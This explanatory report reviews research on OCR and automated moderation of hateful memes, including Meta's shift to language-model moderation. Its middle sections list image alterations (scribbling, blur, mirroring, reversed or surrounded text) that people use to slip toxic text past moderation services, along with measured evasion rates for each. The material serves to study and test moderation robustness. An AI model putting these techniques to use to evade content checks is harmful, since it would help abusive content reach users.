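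The way a system prepares an image for OCR can matter as much as the OCR engine. Kirk and colleagues transcribed 100 memes from each of the Facebook and Pinterest collections and compared the words with the OCR output, using a similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match. They tuned one set of preparation steps to the white, black-edged capitals of the Facebook memes and another to the Pinterest memes, where dark text on a plain background was common. On the Pinterest memes, EasyOCR scored 0.67 with the Pinterest settings and 0.30 with the Facebook settings. On the Facebook memes, it scored 0.32 with the Pinterest settings and 0.53 with the Facebook settings. A platform that tuned its system to one style of meme could therefore miss much of the text in another style, even without an attack.

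These ordinary losses are similar in size to the 5-to-10-point drop that blurred captions caused on HarMeme in *HateProof*, although the two studies used different kinds of F1 score. To avoid attributing ordinary errors to an attack, a study has to use OCR text for the clean scores too.

Mixing the two sources of text can also distort training. *Feels Bad Man* (2022) describes a dataset that combines 5,481 harmless memes from Facebook with 3,442 hateful ones from the forum 4chan. The Facebook memes came with captions, while the researchers extracted the 4chan text with EasyOCR. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn to treat garbled words as a sign of hate. Kirk and colleagues found that a simple text classifier could tell Facebook memes from Pinterest ones 77.4% of the time, perhaps because of the junk OCR left in the Pinterest text. *Feels Bad Man* also includes datasets in which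 both the hateful and the harmless memes come from 4chan, which would expose this shortcut.

### A survey of altered images

In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) looked for deliberately altered images on Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba. Three annotators examined 5,000 images and judged 240 to be both toxic and deliberately altered to avoid moderation. "Toxic" here covers abuse, pornography and malicious advertising.

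The survey is direct evidence that people alter embedded text on social media. It does not show how common the practice is, because Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 5,000 images. It also leaves out images that platforms had already removed, so it may under-represent alterations that moderation systems catch easily.

The researchers derived 21 transformation rules from the 240 images and sorted them into three families:

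- Five rules change the characters. They use an unusual font, a colour close to the background, very small letters, lines through the text or rotated letters.
- Seven rules change the layout. For example, the words may run vertically or in reverse order, overlap, or stand among harmless words with a red circle around each one that matters.
- Nine rules change the finished picture. They include blur, scribbling, cropping, mirroring and rotation.

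Scribbling over the text was the most common alteration, at 46.3% of the 240 images. Blur, the attack with the clearest effect in *HateProof*, appeared in 35 images (14.6%). Seven of the 21 rules are each based on a single image. The survey does not list random specks of noise, which suggests that researchers test them because they are easy to generate.

### Metamorphic tests of moderation services

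Metamorphic testing can find errors in a moderation service without the hand-labelled images that the usual tests require. It relies on a relation that should hold between two inputs. For example, if a service flags a sentence, it should also flag a picture of that sentence with a line drawn through the words, because the meaning is the same. If the service does not flag the picture, it has made an error.

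Wang and colleagues built a tool called OASIS that applies the 21 rules automatically. They started with English and Chinese sentences from existing datasets of toxic text, discarded those that a service did not flag, and turned the rest into altered images. They then calculated the error finding rate:

*Error finding rate = altered images that the service passes / altered images tested*

Since the service flagged all the original sentences, this is a flip rate for toxic content. The table gives the results for abusive language in percent, with the most common alterations first. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published figures, one weighting all 21 rules equally and the other weighting each rule by its share in the survey.

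| Alteration | Share in survey | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbling | 46.3 | 6 | 18 | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| Reversed order | 14.9 | 8 | 4 | 48 | 22 | 26 |
| Blur | 14.6 | 90 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Rotation | 7.9 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 100 | 18 |
| Mirror image | 7.5 | 100 | 86 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless pictures around the text | 5.4 | 100 | 0 | 72 | 10 | 6 |
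| Lines through the text | 3.8 | 78 | 50 | 92 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless words around the text | 1.7 | 98 | 94 | 98 | 2 | 48 |
| Average, equal weights | – | 56 | 48 | 62 | 57 | 41 |
| Average, weighted by survey share | – | 35 | 33 | 52 | 48 | 36 |

The abstract's "up to 100%" refers to the most effective rule against each service. Weighting the rules by how often people used them gives a lower figure, mainly because scribbling was common but seldom worked. The weighted rates are still high, between a third and a half of the altered images.

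Blur defeated every service at least 90% of the time, so its strength matters, but Wang and colleagues do not report it. They asked 20 people to rate the toxicity of 210 altered images, ten for each rule, and the average rating was 4.46 out of 5. Most of the images must have been readable, but the researchers do not report the ratings by rule, so the blurred ones could have been harder to read than the rest. Mirrored text is a doubtful attack because, as the researchers note, people may have to flip the image to read it.

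The original inputs were text rather than images of unaltered text, so the conversion to images could itself have caused some of the errors. This effect was probably small for the commercial services. Each passed no more than 4% of the images under at least one rule, so they could evidently read the text when the alteration did not interfere. A pipeline that combined Tesseract with an open-source hate-speech classifier passed at least 44% of the images under every rule, so its results may include many ordinary OCR failures.

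Some of the failures may have occurred even though the software read the text correctly. Harmless words around the text could have led it to judge the whole harmless, as in the tests that added common words to hateful posts. Baidu let through only 2% of the images with these surrounding words, perhaps because its service uses a list of banned words as well as a neural network. A list can flag one word no matter how many others surround it. In the same test with advertisements, Baidu let through 96%, possibly because an advertisement need not contain a banned word.

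Every rate in the full results for the five services is an even percentage, which suggests 50 images per test. If so, a rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and small differences between services could be due to chance. The images were plain sentences without a photograph, so they test how well the services read and judge text, not how well they interpret the combination of words and picture that makes many memes hateful.

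Wang and colleagues also collected 150 unaltered toxic images from the internet, and the five services caught 97.8% of them on average. Google's service must have caught at least 89%, even if the others caught everything. This is hard to reconcile with the newer test by Qu and colleagues, in which Google's SafeSearch flagged none of 23 plainly shown hateful messages. Wang and colleagues cite the SafeSearch documentation for the Google product, though they may have combined SafeSearch with another Google service. The two tests also used different images, but the conflict still makes Wang and colleagues' Google results less certain.

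The tests used the versions available on 1 March 2023, and the companies have had more than three years to change them. *MTTM* (2023), an earlier project, used metamorphic testing to check such services on altered typed text without images. It found maximum error rates of 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei.

Wang and colleagues could not retrain the commercial services, but they retrained the open-source pipeline on 1,000 altered images that it had missed. Its error rate fell from 100% to 24% under blur and from 76% to 16% under scribbling. But all the added examples were toxic, so the classifier may have learned to treat garbled text as toxic. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences did not fall, but the researchers did not test it on altered images with harmless text.

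### Facebook's text reader

Platforms publish little about how well they read embedded text. *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018) gives the most detailed account, describing the OCR system that Facebook ran on images from Facebook and Instagram. One network found each word, and a second read it character by character with the CTC method. The second network did not need a dictionary, which should have helped with slang and misspellings.

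Rosetta first shrank each picture to 800 pixels on its longer side, because larger images made text detection much slower and only slightly more accurate. Lettering 10 pixels high in a picture 1,600 pixels wide would have shrunk to 5 pixels before detection, so this resizing alone could have caused Rosetta to miss small text.

The researchers trained Rosetta on about 400,000 artificial examples because the standard dataset contained too few images with overlaid text. They made the examples by printing words over public Facebook photographs in various fonts and sizes, with distortions. They also shifted the word boxes at random during training to prepare the second network for badly placed ones, which improved overall performance by a relative 1.54%. They do not describe a test with deliberately altered text.

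The Rosetta paper gives only relative accuracy, so the share of words that the system misread is unknown. Ignoring capital letters and accepting words with one wrong character made the loss of correctly read words 37% smaller. The paper describes such errors as acceptable for many uses, such as search and recommendation. A search engine can often match a word with one wrong letter, but a hate-speech classifier may not recognise it.

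### Meta's move to language models

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since begun to replace older moderation tools. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and adapt quickly to code words, slang and new meanings of emojis. It said it would introduce them across its apps once they consistently outperformed its current methods. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools use large language models.

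The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing a Financial Times article, reported that by June language models had taken over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle at Meta. Meta had used Google's Gemini for some of this work and was switching to its own model, Muse Spark. Researchers have found that Gemini models often miss faint or hidden text, but the reports do not specify which version Meta used or whether it also ran OCR.

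Meta's claims about the new systems concern how well they judge content more than how well they read text in images. Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies, touts usage of AI* (2026) reports that the company's director of content policy told an audience in April that language models are good at understanding coded language and context. That ability is useful only if the model has read the words correctly. Meta also says that in its tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Employees quoted in Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) say that the systems often misunderstand nuance and remove harmless posts. Neither account gives separate results for images with embedded text.

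Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. This figure does not include hateful posts that the systems missed. Meta also plans to use AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If that AI misreads the same blurred captions as the moderation model, the estimate will omit the missed memes too. Human reviewers would have to check a random sample of images to find them.

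### Reports from users

Hateful posts that stay online after users report them are even weaker evidence about OCR. For *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* (2026), researchers from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 Instagram accounts and 103 posts in January and February 2026. They reported anonymously, as an ordinary user might, and waited two weeks for each result. Instagram removed 11 accounts and 8 posts, or 7.5% of the total.

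A user report draws attention to a post whether or not OCR software has read it correctly. If the post stays up, a reviewer may have decided that it breaks no rule, or nobody may have looked at it. In reply to 20 of the account reports, Instagram said it could not review them because its team was concentrating on the most severe cases. Much of the material was video. Meta told Jewish Insider that it had removed over two-thirds of the accounts and posts before the ADL published its findings, and that some of the others broke no rules. The ADL had by then sent the full list directly to the company.

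The ADL report contains two examples of apparent evasion. Some accounts paired extremist images or videos with captions about unrelated subjects such as gardening, much as spammers filled their emails with irrelevant text. A clothing seller blurred the hate symbol in a photograph of a T-shirt but left it recognisable to customers. The photograph is no longer online, but the ADL does not say who removed it or why, so it is unknown whether the blur ever fooled Instagram's software.
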